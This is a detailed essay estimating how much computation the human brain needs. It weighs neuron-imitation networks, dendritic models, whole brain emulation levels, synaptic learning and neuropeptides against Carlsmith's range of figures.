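The case for a much larger figure rests mainly on one experiment. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how big an artificial network must be to reproduce a neuron's full output, millisecond by millisecond, from all its inputs. They first posted the work in 2019, and the journal *Neuron* published the final version in 2021.

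Nobody can record all the inputs of a real neuron, so Beniaguev and colleagues used a simulated one. Other researchers had built this compartmental model from a layer 5 pyramidal neuron in a rat's cortex. The model's dendrites have 639 compartments with up to 12 types of ion channel in each, and it can produce both calcium spikes and NMDA spikes. The team placed an excitatory and an inhibitory synapse on each stretch of dendrite and sent them random spikes at a changing rate. At most, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses each receiving one spike per second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses each receiving four. The simulated cell fired about once a second on average.

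They then trained artificial networks on these inputs and outputs. For every millisecond, a network received the recent history of spikes at every synapse and had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire. The successful design was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at each time step, with seven layers of 128 units each.

To measure how well a network predicted spikes, they used a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC. Take one random millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it didn't. The AUC is the probability that the network gave the first a higher score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 2020 version of the paper gives these results:

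| Simulated cell | Artificial network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1 hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Full layer 5 cell | 7 hidden layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |

The seven-layer network also explained 94.6% of the variance in the cell body's voltage. When the cell had no NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer did about as well on both measures, even though the cell still had its branching dendrites and calcium spikes. So most of the extra depth is needed because of one type of receptor. Inputs to the far end of the apical dendrite affected the network's predictions when the cell had NMDA receptors, but had almost no influence when it didn't.

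The team also trained a network to imitate a single dendritic branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse neuron, and found that four hidden units were enough. One of these units responded most when synapses were activated in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body. The network could predict the effect of activating the synapses in different orders, even though it had trained only on random patterns.

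*Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the published version, gives the depth as five to eight layers, compared with seven in the preprint. It also reports that the network generalised well to inputs far outside its training data, so the network is less likely to have merely memorised the cell's responses to one kind of noise. It describes each branch as comparing its inputs with a set of template patterns in space and time.

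The network's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* describes it as 99% accurate, but an AUC of 0.99 doesn't mean the network got 99% of the spikes right. The cell fired in only about one millisecond in a thousand, so a network that never predicted a spike would be correct 99.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that measures of this type can fail to separate good predictions of spike timing from poor ones, because the silent milliseconds dominate them. To turn the network's scores into predicted spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms per second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these were probably real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which the measure counts as errors.

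The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out to Quanta Magazine that the experiment compares the artificial network with a simulation, which is itself a model. No one has checked the network against the complete inputs and outputs of a living cell. Lindsay thought real neurons might be even more complex, since the simulation probably leaves things out. But some of the detail in the simulation may make no difference to what the brain does with the cell.

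Beniaguev had expected three or four layers to be enough. The team concluded that a cortical neuron is a sophisticated computational unit, and that networks of these neurons are deeper and potentially more powerful than they appear from their wiring. Segev has called on AI developers to replace each simple unit in their networks with a small deep network. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, thinks it is an open question whether this would give AI any advantage.

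### From one imitation to a whole brain

Kim and colleagues put the size of the seven-layer network at 9.2 million parameters. Since the network uses each of its weights once per time step, a millisecond of imitation takes about 9 million multiplications and as many additions. The total for a brain follows in two steps:

- One neuron: 9.2 million weights × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 steps per second = about 2e10 FLOP/s
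- Whole brain: 2e10 FLOP/s × 1e11 neurons = about 2e21 FLOP/s

The first figure is close to the 1e10 that Carlsmith gives for the same network. The second is above 1e21, a level he thought had less than a 10% chance of being necessary. Even when the cell's input peaks at about 16,000 spikes per second, the network uses more than a million FLOPs per incoming spike, compared with 1 to 100 in the simple count.

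The second step assumes that every neuron in the brain is as hard to imitate as a large layer 5 cell, which is wrong. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. If we apply the same compute per neuron only to the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex, the total drops to about 3e20 FLOP/s, which is still about 300,000 times Carlsmith's median of 1e15.

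Beniaguev and colleagues didn't make this calculation. They presented their network as a substitute for the compartmental model, which takes several orders of magnitude longer to run. They described the network's size as an upper bound on the complexity of the neuron's behaviour, because a better search might find a smaller network. There is a separate dispute over whether the size of a fitted network measures the neuron's computation at all.

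### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

The cell in that experiment came from a rat, and human cells are bigger. According to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, the dendrites of a human pyramidal neuron in layers 2 and 3 total 11.6 millimetres in length on average, compared with 5.5 in rodents. The extra length leaves room for more separate events. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues describe, a human neuron from these layers could support about 25 NMDA spikes at once without interference between them, while a rat neuron could support 14. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), which proposed this count as a measure of a neuron's complexity, treats it as a lower bound because many more branches could act separately if they didn't have to do so at the same time.

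Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the imitation experiment into a way of comparing cells. They built compartmental models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex, and adjusted the inputs so that every cell fired about once a second. They then trained the same three-layer network to imitate each one. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the neuron to be. Their functional complexity index converts the AUC into a score:

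index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

A cell scores 0 if the network reaches an AUC of 0.999 and 1 if it reaches only 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Layer 5 cells scored higher than those from layers 2 and 3 in rats, while in humans, cells from layers 2 and 3 scored higher than those from layers 4 and 5.

Two properties explained most of the difference between the species. Total dendritic surface area, considered alone, accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also mattered, because human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage and human synapses pass more current. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less. Adding either the steeper response or the stronger current alone raised the scores only slightly, so the large effect required both.

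The final version appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026. In the university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, Steigman (2026) quotes Segev calling a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". Steigman suggests that powerful neurons, as well as large numbers of them, may help explain human intelligence. Steigman also describes human neurons as more complex than those of "other mammals", but the study compared them only with rat neurons.

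The differences are smaller in the original units. The team's data, released with the paper as *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, show the three-layer network reaching an AUC of about 0.993 to 0.996 on the human cells and 0.997 to 0.998 on the rat cells. On average, the network fell about twice as far short of a perfect score on the human cells. The ranking seems fairly robust, since it barely changed when Aizenbud and colleagues tried networks of other depths on some of the cells. But they note that the numerical scores depend on the network they chose.

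Their simulated dendrites also had no sodium or calcium channels, so the index does not reflect the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human tissue. If these spikes matter in the living brain, the true gap between the species could be wider.

None of this gives a FLOP/s figure for a human neuron. The index measures how poorly a network of fixed size performs, not how much larger it would have to be to perform well. A forecaster replacing the rat neuron in the 2e21 estimate with a human one has some reason to raise the estimate, but no measurement of how much to raise it.

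## Does a large fitted network mean a large computation?

The figure of 2e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain comes from the size of the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one simulated rat neuron. It is a reasonable estimate of the brain's compute only if the neuron does about as much computation as the network. That is doubtful, because by 2023 other researchers had imitated the same simulated neuron with a network more than a thousand times smaller.

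### A smaller network for the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used data released by Beniaguev and colleagues to test a more neuron-like model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. They suspected that the original network was so big because its design suited the job badly. It was a convolutional network, which has no memory, so each layer reprocesses the last 35 milliseconds of its input at every millisecond. A cell doesn't have to do this, because its voltage and internal chemistry carry the effects of earlier input.

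The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores a few numbers, called memory units, for the same purpose. Each millisecond, it goes through four steps:

1. An arriving spike adds to a trace at its synapse, which then fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer reads the traces and the memory units and works out an update for each unit.
3. Each memory unit fades slightly and takes in its update.
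4. Weighted sums of the memory units give the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

In the third step, a unit with time constant τ changes according to this formula, where Δt is one millisecond and λ is a fixed scaling factor:

new value = κ × old value + λ(1 − κ) × update, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Training adjusts each unit's decay time constant, τ. A unit with a τ of 25 milliseconds keeps 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next.

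A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs on each of 45 virtual branches and passes only those totals to the hidden layer. This saves a lot of parameters because, without branches, each of the 1,278 inputs needs its own weight for each of 40 hidden units. Those weights make up about 51,000 of the unbranched model's 53,000 parameters.

The table compares the models on the same data. The AUC measures how well a model predicts spikes, and the original network reached 0.991. The last column assumes that a program uses every parameter once per millisecond, at two FLOPs each, for 1e11 neurons.

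| Model | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire point neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e17 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1e18 |
| Standard Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6e18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1.1e19 |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5e19 |
| Original seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 | 1.8e21 |

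Rounding the Branch-ELM up to 1e4 parameters gives 2e18 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the original estimate. The LSTM is about 35 times smaller than the original network, even though it has no parts modelled on dendrites. This suggests that much of the original network's size is probably due to its lack of memory and has little to do with dendrites.

The models in the table all take one step per millisecond, so their compute falls roughly in line with their parameter count. Other models with fewer parameters don't always use less compute, because a small model can make up for its size by running for longer. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a single artificial neuron can reproduce any circuit of a given size if it runs for enough steps.

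### Arithmetic on zeros

Even the lower figures include a lot of wasted arithmetic. In the simulated data, an input channel carries 1 for an excitatory spike, −1 for an inhibitory spike and 0 the rest of the time. At the peak rate of about 16,000 spikes per second, almost 99% of the entries are zero.

In Carlsmith's breakdown of the original network, the first layer, which reads these raw inputs, does 5.7 million of the roughly 9 million multiplications per millisecond. So more than 60% of the compute goes to processing inputs that are nearly all zeros. If a program skipped the zeros, the first layer would need only about 72,000 additions. But the other six layers would still need 3.4 million multiplications and as many additions, so the whole-brain estimate would fall only to about 7e20 FLOP/s.

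Skipping zeros also reduces the computation for the smallest Branch-ELM. It has 65 synapses on each of its 45 branches, so 2,925 of its 5,329 parameters are synaptic weights. All its traces fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total per branch and use a synaptic weight only when a spike arrives. That leaves about 2,400 parameters to use every millisecond, or 4.8e6 FLOP/s per neuron. The total is about 5e17 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons and 8e16 for the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex. The cortical total is inside Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17.

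The simulated cell still does more than a point neuron. The integrate-and-fire model in the table did much worse, which Spieler and colleagues take as a sign that matching the cell requires a more flexible model. An ELM neuron with one memory unit and no hidden layer did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.926. To match the cell closely, the full model needed 10 to 20 memory units and had to combine inputs nonlinearly, though it could simply add the inputs within a branch.

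Fits like these set an upper bound only on the compute needed to imitate this simulated cell. Imitating a living neuron might take more, partly because the random inputs in the simulation may be unlike those a neuron receives in a working brain.

### The limit set by a branching tree

Carlsmith also describes an argument from Dario Amodei that doesn't depend on fitting a network. Amodei suggested that much of what dendrites do is add up groups of inputs and apply a nonlinear function, such as an S-shaped curve, to each total. In a branching tree, each branch passes its result to only one place, and there can't be more of these functions than inputs. This limits how much compute the functions can add.

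Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, with one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function:

- Point neuron: 1,000 additions + 10 for the final function = 1,010 FLOPs
- Neuron with ten dendritic subunits: 10 × (100 additions + 10 for the function) + 10 additions at the cell body + 10 for the final function = 1,120 FLOPs

The ten subunits raise the total by only 11%. Each one adds 11 FLOPs, so even a subunit for every input would add only 11,000 FLOPs, about eleven times what the point neuron uses. Ten FLOPs is also a high estimate for a nonlinear function, since the simplest ones in AI use less than one.

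The tree shape is essential because if each of the ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, as units in a fully connected artificial network do, the first stage alone would take 10,000 additions. Dendrites aren't wired like that, although spikes that travel back from the cell body into the branches complicate this description.

Several of Carlsmith's experts found the argument plausible. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large-scale brain models, suggested that including dendritic nonlinearities might roughly double the compute (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith*). Barak Pearlmutter was also sympathetic, but he stressed that models without a tree structure are different (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*).

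The elevenfold ceiling depends on counting operations for all 1,000 inputs at every step, but the simple count of brain compute includes operations only for spikes that arrive. If each input carries one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, so the point neuron needs about 11 FLOPs per millisecond (one addition and the final function). If the program must still update every subunit each millisecond, the total is 121 FLOPs with ten subunits, about 11 times the point neuron's, and 1,111 FLOPs with 100 subunits, about 100 times. With a subunit for every input, the multiplier is about 1,000.

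The dendrites need the same amount of compute under either way of counting. The multiplier rises because the point neuron now needs so much less. With 100 subunits, the cell needs about 1.1e6 FLOP/s, or 1.1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is roughly what Carlsmith already allows at the top of his range.

A program may not have to update every branch each millisecond. A branch with ten inputs receives a spike only about once every 100 milliseconds at these rates, and it needs no updates while at rest. If one update per spike were enough, the dendrites would add only about 11 FLOPs per millisecond to the point neuron's 11, which doubles the total however many subunits there are. But the current through an NMDA receptor outlasts the spike that triggered it by tens of milliseconds, so some branches would need several updates per spike, and nobody has worked out how many.

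Shaul Druckmann, a neurobiologist at Stanford, raised a more basic objection in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann*. He called small multi-layer models of dendrites "really just a guess" about how a neuron responds to realistic inputs. Clustered inputs trigger the strongest nonlinear effects, and there is evidence that they occur in living brains. Testing a neuron with random inputs may therefore make it look easier to model than it is. Druckmann noted that adding NMDA receptors had already brought the fitted network to seven layers and that other features might require many more. He said ten layers might be manageable but 500 would be "a pain".

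The ELM neuron weakens part of this objection, because it matches the same cell, NMDA receptors included, with a single hidden layer and some memory. The seven layers came from the convolutional design. But Spieler and colleagues used the same random inputs, so Druckmann's worry about realistic inputs still stands.

Druckmann doubts that we know enough to say how much each real neuron contributes, but he would be extremely surprised if a working model of human intelligence included much biophysical detail. He expects such models to look more like giant networks of simple artificial neurons.

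### Predicting a cell and matching its abilities

Even if nobody could find a smaller network that imitates the neuron, the neuron might not be able to do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane. Predicting its path may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do everything the supercomputer can.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a single cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thought success on a task believed to need a very large network would be very strong evidence against simple neuron models. Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single biological neuron could classify digits.

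Classifying digits may be too easy a task to settle the question. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), Safaai, Richards and colleagues found that a linear classifier did better than ten artificial neurons with dendrites, one for each digit. The classifier only computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and picks the largest. The two had different numbers of parameters, so this isn't a fair comparison of the designs, but it does show that a neuron could pass the test without doing nearly as much computation as a seven-layer network.

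Dendrites gave little advantage in an early attempt to train a simulated neuron. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev used the perceptron rule, a simple method for training a single threshold unit, to teach a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to fire for some input patterns and stay silent for others. The cell did about as well as an artificial threshold unit. The training rule, which was designed for a unit without dendrites, may explain this result as much as the cell does.

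With a newer training method, the same type of cell can do much more. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from June, introduces TwinProp, an algorithm that trains a simulated cell using a deep network that imitates it. TwinProp uses backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, through this deep network to calculate how to change each synapse's strength and its place on the dendrites. The simulated cell learned to classify natural images and sounds with high accuracy, and did much better than a threshold unit or an integrate-and-fire neuron. It also learned XOR, random logical functions and 10-bit parity, which means deciding whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Removing the dendritic nonlinearities or collapsing the dendritic tree made the cell perform much worse.

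This is the best evidence so far that dendrites give a single cell abilities that a point neuron lacks. It says less about how much compute those abilities take. Parity sounds hard, but ten threshold units can compute it. Let unit k output 1 if at least k inputs are on, and 0 otherwise. Then

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … + h₉ − h₁₀

equals 1 when the number of active inputs is odd and 0 when it is even. This takes little more than a hundred additions. The image and sound tasks are harder to convert into FLOPs. To do that, someone would have to find the smallest artificial network that matches the cell's accuracy on each of them. The cell also learned by backpropagation, which real neurons probably don't use, so the result shows what its dendrites could do with ideal synapses rather than what they learn to do in an animal.

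Experiments on living cells have shown a simpler version of the same ability. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* describes how French researchers used lasers to release glutamate at chosen points on a single neuron. Some of the stimuli stood for shapes and others for colours, and the neuron had to respond only to certain combinations. It solved the problem, which no single threshold unit can do. Scientific American reported in August 2026 on a study in *Science* that found the first direct evidence in animals that dendrites can process information independently of the cell body. As with XOR, these findings are evidence against the point neuron model, but they don't imply a large compute figure.

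The ELM neuron illustrates why a model's abilities shouldn't be credited to the cell it imitates. With 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters, a single ELM neuron reached 77% on Pathfinder-X, which tests whether a model can tell if a path connects two dots in an image presented as a sequence of some 16,000 pixels. Standard transformers failed to learn the task. But this ELM neuron was far larger than the one needed to imitate the rat neuron. On a shorter version of the test, accuracy fell from about 72% with 150 memory units to 63% with 25 and 57% with 10, where guessing would give 50%. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these tests about what biological neurons can learn.

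### When a small model fits well

Inferring a small computation from a small model is just as risky. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Physics*, Christopher Lynn of Yale used simultaneous recordings of many neurons to predict each neuron's activity from that of the others. His model has the same mathematical form as a single artificial neuron. According to Summarised Essays' *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity* (2026), the model explained more than 90% of the variability in the mouse hippocampus and visual cortex, and five inputs were enough for the median neuron. Scientific Frontline, in *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), takes this to mean that neurons mostly work as simple on-off switches.

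Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. The title refers to the problem that a coastline gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, and Dehghani thinks that a neuron's apparent complexity also depends on how finely we measure it. He gives the example of an imaginary cell with two branches, each with three inputs that are either on or off:

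probability of firing = 0.06 + 0.40 × (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆)

A branch affects this cell only when all three of its inputs are on. A simple additive model given all six inputs captures 55% of the information they carry about firing. Given only a summary of each branch, it captures 81% of the information left in those summaries, and given only a single value for the cell body, it captures 99% of the information left in that value. The cell is the same in each case, but it looks simpler because the coarser measurements already combine the inputs or leave out detail.

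Lynn's 90% is a share of all the uncertainty about a neuron's activity, a more demanding measure than the one in this example. This result is evidence that simple models can predict neurons well at the scale of these recordings. Summarised Essays gives the same figure for the worm *C. elegans*, but Dehghani puts it at 62%. However, the model's weights describe statistical links between recorded cells, which need not be synapses. A neuron's neighbours may predict its activity well because they process similar inputs in a similar way, in which case we can learn little from the prediction about how much processing each cell does.

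### Whether networks gain from dendrites

For forecasts, the effect of dendrites on what a large network can do matters more than what one neuron can do in isolation. If a few extra point neurons can do the same job as dendrites, a forecaster has less reason to multiply the compute estimate for every cell.

*Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (Jones, Richards and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that suits dendrites. A network has to sort samples of 200 inputs into four classes that differ only in which inputs tend to vary together. No input is informative by itself, so a single layer of ordinary units can't solve the task. Four artificial neurons with small dendritic trees could learn it, provided their dendrites were nonlinear and their synapses could move during training. In the version with seven compartments per neuron, each neuron had 280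 synapses. By the compute figures in Amodei's argument, the six compartments beyond the cell body add only about a quarter to the compute of a point neuron with the same inputs.

Safaai and colleagues used a similar model on ordinary image classification and found smaller benefits. Spreading a limited number of synapses over a dendritic tree improved accuracy in small populations of neurons, but the gain shrank as the population grew. With 64 neurons and 1,200 synapses on each, a shallow tree had a small advantage under one rule for combining inputs and no clear advantage under the other. Deeper trees did no better than shallow ones on clean images when both had the same number of compartments, synapses and parameters.

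Dendrites were more useful when the images were noisy. Deep trees kept more of their accuracy when inhibition divided the excitatory signal, as it does at many real synapses, instead of subtracting from it. In a larger network, dendritic layers used fewer connections than the standard layers they replaced and were just as accurate. Safaai and colleagues cite earlier work in which dendritic structure also made networks more parameter-efficient. These savings apply to the finished network, but learning which connections to keep can require a much larger set of candidates during training.

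If these results carry over to brains, dendrites may let a capable network evolve with fewer cells and less wiring. That would make them valuable to an animal without adding much to the compute a machine needs. But the networks are tiny compared with the brain, and dendrites may matter more for tasks other than image classification.

### How much to multiply by

The multiplier over a point neuron depends heavily on whether the program processes every input each millisecond or only the spikes that arrive. The table gives multipliers for both cases. In the second, it assumes the program still updates every branch or hidden unit each millisecond. For the fitted networks, the table uses the peak input rate and compares against an integrate-and-fire neuron.

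| Model of the neuron | Every input each millisecond | Arriving spikes only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 10 subunits | 1.1 | 11 |
| Tree with 100 subunits | 2 | 100 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 4 | about 200 |
| Original seven-layer network | about 7,000 | about 300,000 |

The last column is the right one for a forecaster who starts from the simple spike count. Leaving aside the original network, which is clearly larger than necessary, the column supports multiplying the compute for firing decisions by about 10 to 200. If a point neuron needs 1e4 FLOP/s, as Izhikevich's does, the whole brain would need 1e16 to 2e17 FLOP/s. That is around the top of Carlsmith's range and at least 10,000 times lower than 2e21.

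The other evidence mostly favours the lower part of this range. Eliasmith's guess was a factor of two, ten threshold units are enough for the parity task, and the image networks gained little from dendrites once they had a few dozen neurons. A multiplier based on a large cortical cell is also too high for the small cells that make up most of the brain's neurons. Clustered inputs are the main reason to go higher, and human neurons may need more than the rat cell did, but nobody has yet measured a multiplier for either. All these figures assume fixed synapse strengths, so they leave out the compute needed to change them.

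## The case that learning, molecules and glia add much more

The estimates so far treat synapse strengths as fixed and cover only what neurons do with spikes. But the brain changes its connections as it learns, slow-acting chemicals spread through its tissue, and it has about as many glia as neurons. Forecasters who think a computer must reproduce all of this can arrive at estimates far above 1e17 FLOP/s.

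Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has the widest range of such figures. It lists levels of detail at which someone might simulate a brain, and estimates the compute for each level by multiplying the number of things to track by the FLOPs per update and the updates per second.

| Level of detail | Things to track | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
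|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 100 | 1e15 |
| Spiking network | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| Electrophysiology (voltages and ion currents) | 1e15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| Metabolome (small molecules) | 1e18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
| Proteome (proteins) | 1e19 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
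| States of protein complexes | 1e20 states | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| Positions of complexes in the cell | 1e21 states | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 molecules | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

(The spiking-network total is as published, although it doesn't match its inputs.) The level of detail chosen greatly affects the dates. The roadmap estimates that, on the price trend for supercomputers, $1 million would buy enough compute for a spiking network in 2019 and for the metabolome in 2044. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the dates are 2042 and 2087.

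The roadmap assumes that below some level in this list, the details of the brain stop mattering, but nobody knows where that level is or whether it exists. Not every system has such a level. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following each atom, but they can't predict turbulence in a fluid without simulating its smallest scales.

Participants in the 2007 workshop poll generally favoured a range from the spiking network to the metabolome, which spans seven orders of magnitude. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought that an early emulation might need some elements as detailed as protein complexes, although most of a mature one could run at the level of spiking networks or electrophysiology. The first emulations may need extra detail because their builders will not yet know what they can safely leave out.

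Randal Koene, who took part in the roadmap, gives a reason not to rely on it much. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to work out what an unknown component does. Without a way to do that, it is hard to tell which details matter.

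A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute used the poll anyway. It draws the required level of detail at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. Compared with electrophysiology, the next less detailed level takes 10,000 times less compute, and the next more detailed level takes 1,000 times more.

### What learning adds

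People who already know how to tie their shoes learn almost nothing by doing it again, so a program could do that task without simulating learning. But brains can also learn new tasks, so a full estimate has to include learning.

Simulating the growth of new connections takes little compute because it happens rarely. Zuo and colleagues (2005) found that adult mice lost and formed only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small bumps that hold many synapses, over two weeks. At 5%, synapses that each receive one spike every ten seconds would together receive more than two million spikes for each spine that turns over. A program could use a million FLOPs on each of these changes and still average less than one FLOP per spike.

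Under Hebbian learning rules, a synapse gets stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the cells on both sides of it, sometimes together with another signal such as reward. Carlsmith estimates that each update takes about 3 to 5 FLOPs. If each of the 1e13 to 1e15 spikes that arrive at synapses every second causes one update, the total is 3e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s.

AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how each weight should change. Carlsmith estimates that this backward calculation takes about as much compute as running the network forward, so learning roughly doubles the total. Three of the experts he consulted, Konrad Kording, Barak Pearlmutter and Blake Richards, favoured figures of about this size for the brain, although neuroscientists disagree about whether it uses anything like gradient descent.

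Some learning methods use the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and would need vastly more compute in a network as large as the brain. Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain used them. Other methods make random changes and keep those that bring reward. They take less compute per step than gradient descent, but Richards thought people learn from too little data to be using them.

A better reason for a higher figure is that a simple synapse either changes easily, so new experiences soon overwrite old memories, or resists change and can't learn much. Benna and Fusi (2016) proposed that each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds and influence one another. The fast variables can record new experiences while the slow ones preserve older memories.

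Carlsmith very roughly estimates that such synapses take 2 to 30 times as much compute as synapses with a single number. Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) gave AI agents synapses of this type and found that the agents forgot less when they learned new things. Each synapse had 30 extra variables, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

An increase that small is plausible in general, because slow variables need fewer updates. Suppose each variable changes half as fast as the one before it, and the program updates it half as often. However many variables there are, the total number of updates is then less than twice that of the fastest variable, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … stays below 2.

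Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, which leaves his overall range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s unchanged. But he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, mainly because a program may also need to update synapses between spikes. If several variables at each synapse keep affecting one another during that time, the program may have to update them every millisecond. At ten FLOPs per update, the estimate would rise to between 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP/s.

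Nobody has shown that synapses need such close tracking. Some learning depends on differences of a few milliseconds between spikes, but a program can record spike times without updating the synapse between spikes. Many of the chemical processes behind lasting changes take seconds or minutes.

### Tuning ion channels

Experience changes a neuron's ion channels as well as its synapses, and changes to the channels affect how easily the neuron fires. Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might learn by optimising both. To adjust a synapse usefully, the brain has to work out how that synapse contributed to the neuron's firing. If it can do this for synapses, it could presumably do it for ion channels, which are much more numerous.

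How much channel tuning adds depends on whether the brain tunes channels one by one or in groups. The rat neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues simulated has 639 dendritic compartments with up to 12 types of channel in each. If the brain adjusts the density of each type in each compartment, that is at most 7,668 adjustable numbers, about as many as the neuron has synapses, so the number of things to learn would roughly double. Adjusting every channel separately would take far more compute, but a cell has to build and move channels to change their numbers, which limits how often it can change them.

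### Dendrites as an aid to learning

In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) argue that dendrites may be more important for learning than for processing inputs. They accept that dendrites do their own computation. But if a neuron with dendrites is equivalent to a deep network, a network of point neurons can do the same job, so this computation doesn't explain why a brain would need dendrites.

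They argue that a brain can't run gradient descent the way a computer does. Error signals would have to travel backwards through connections that carry signals forwards, and they would arrive after the activity they relate to had ended. Neuromodulators can carry a general signal such as reward, but they act slowly and on many cells at once. A neuron with separate compartments can hold its ordinary activity in one and information about its errors in another, where nearby synapses can use it.

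One of the models they review, by Urbanczik and Senn (2014), has two compartments. The dendrite learns to predict how active the cell body will be, while other inputs push the cell body towards a target. Each synapse on the dendrite then changes according to this rule:

change in weight = η × (f(u) − f(v)) × r

Here u is the voltage at the cell body, v is the voltage the dendrite alone would produce there, f converts a voltage into a firing rate, r is the rate of spikes arriving at the synapse, and η sets the speed of learning. When the dendrite's prediction is right, the difference is zero and learning stops.

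The rule takes little compute. The difference between f(u) and f(v) is the same for every synapse on the dendrite, so a program can calculate it once per neuron and then do a multiplication and an addition for each active synapse. A computer can also easily send errors backwards, so it may not need dendrites for this purpose. If von Hünerbein and colleagues are right, dendrites could be essential to the brain and still be a poor reason to raise the compute estimate.

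The evidence that brains learn this way is indirect. Dendrites in moving rats produce many more spikes than cell bodies, and experiments in the 1990s found that inhibition near the cell body can silence a neuron while its dendrites keep responding. The two parts can therefore carry different signals, as the model requires, but this doesn't show that the difference between those signals drives learning.

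### Neuropeptides and other spreading chemicals

Dario Amodei stressed to Carlsmith that a mechanism can be essential to behaviour without adding much to the compute estimate. Neuromodulators, for example, alter how individual neurons respond and can completely change what a circuit does. Many are neuropeptides, relatively large molecules that drift through the space between cells. Smith and colleagues (2019) found genetic evidence for dozens of separate neuropeptide networks connecting cortical neurons.

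Neuropeptides are slow and imprecise compared with spikes. They can last for minutes and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away. Their receptors produce effects that begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Neurons also release them rarely. In a review, Leng and Ludwig (2008) estimated about 400 spikes for each packet released in one well-studied set of nerve endings. They described peptides as "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another.

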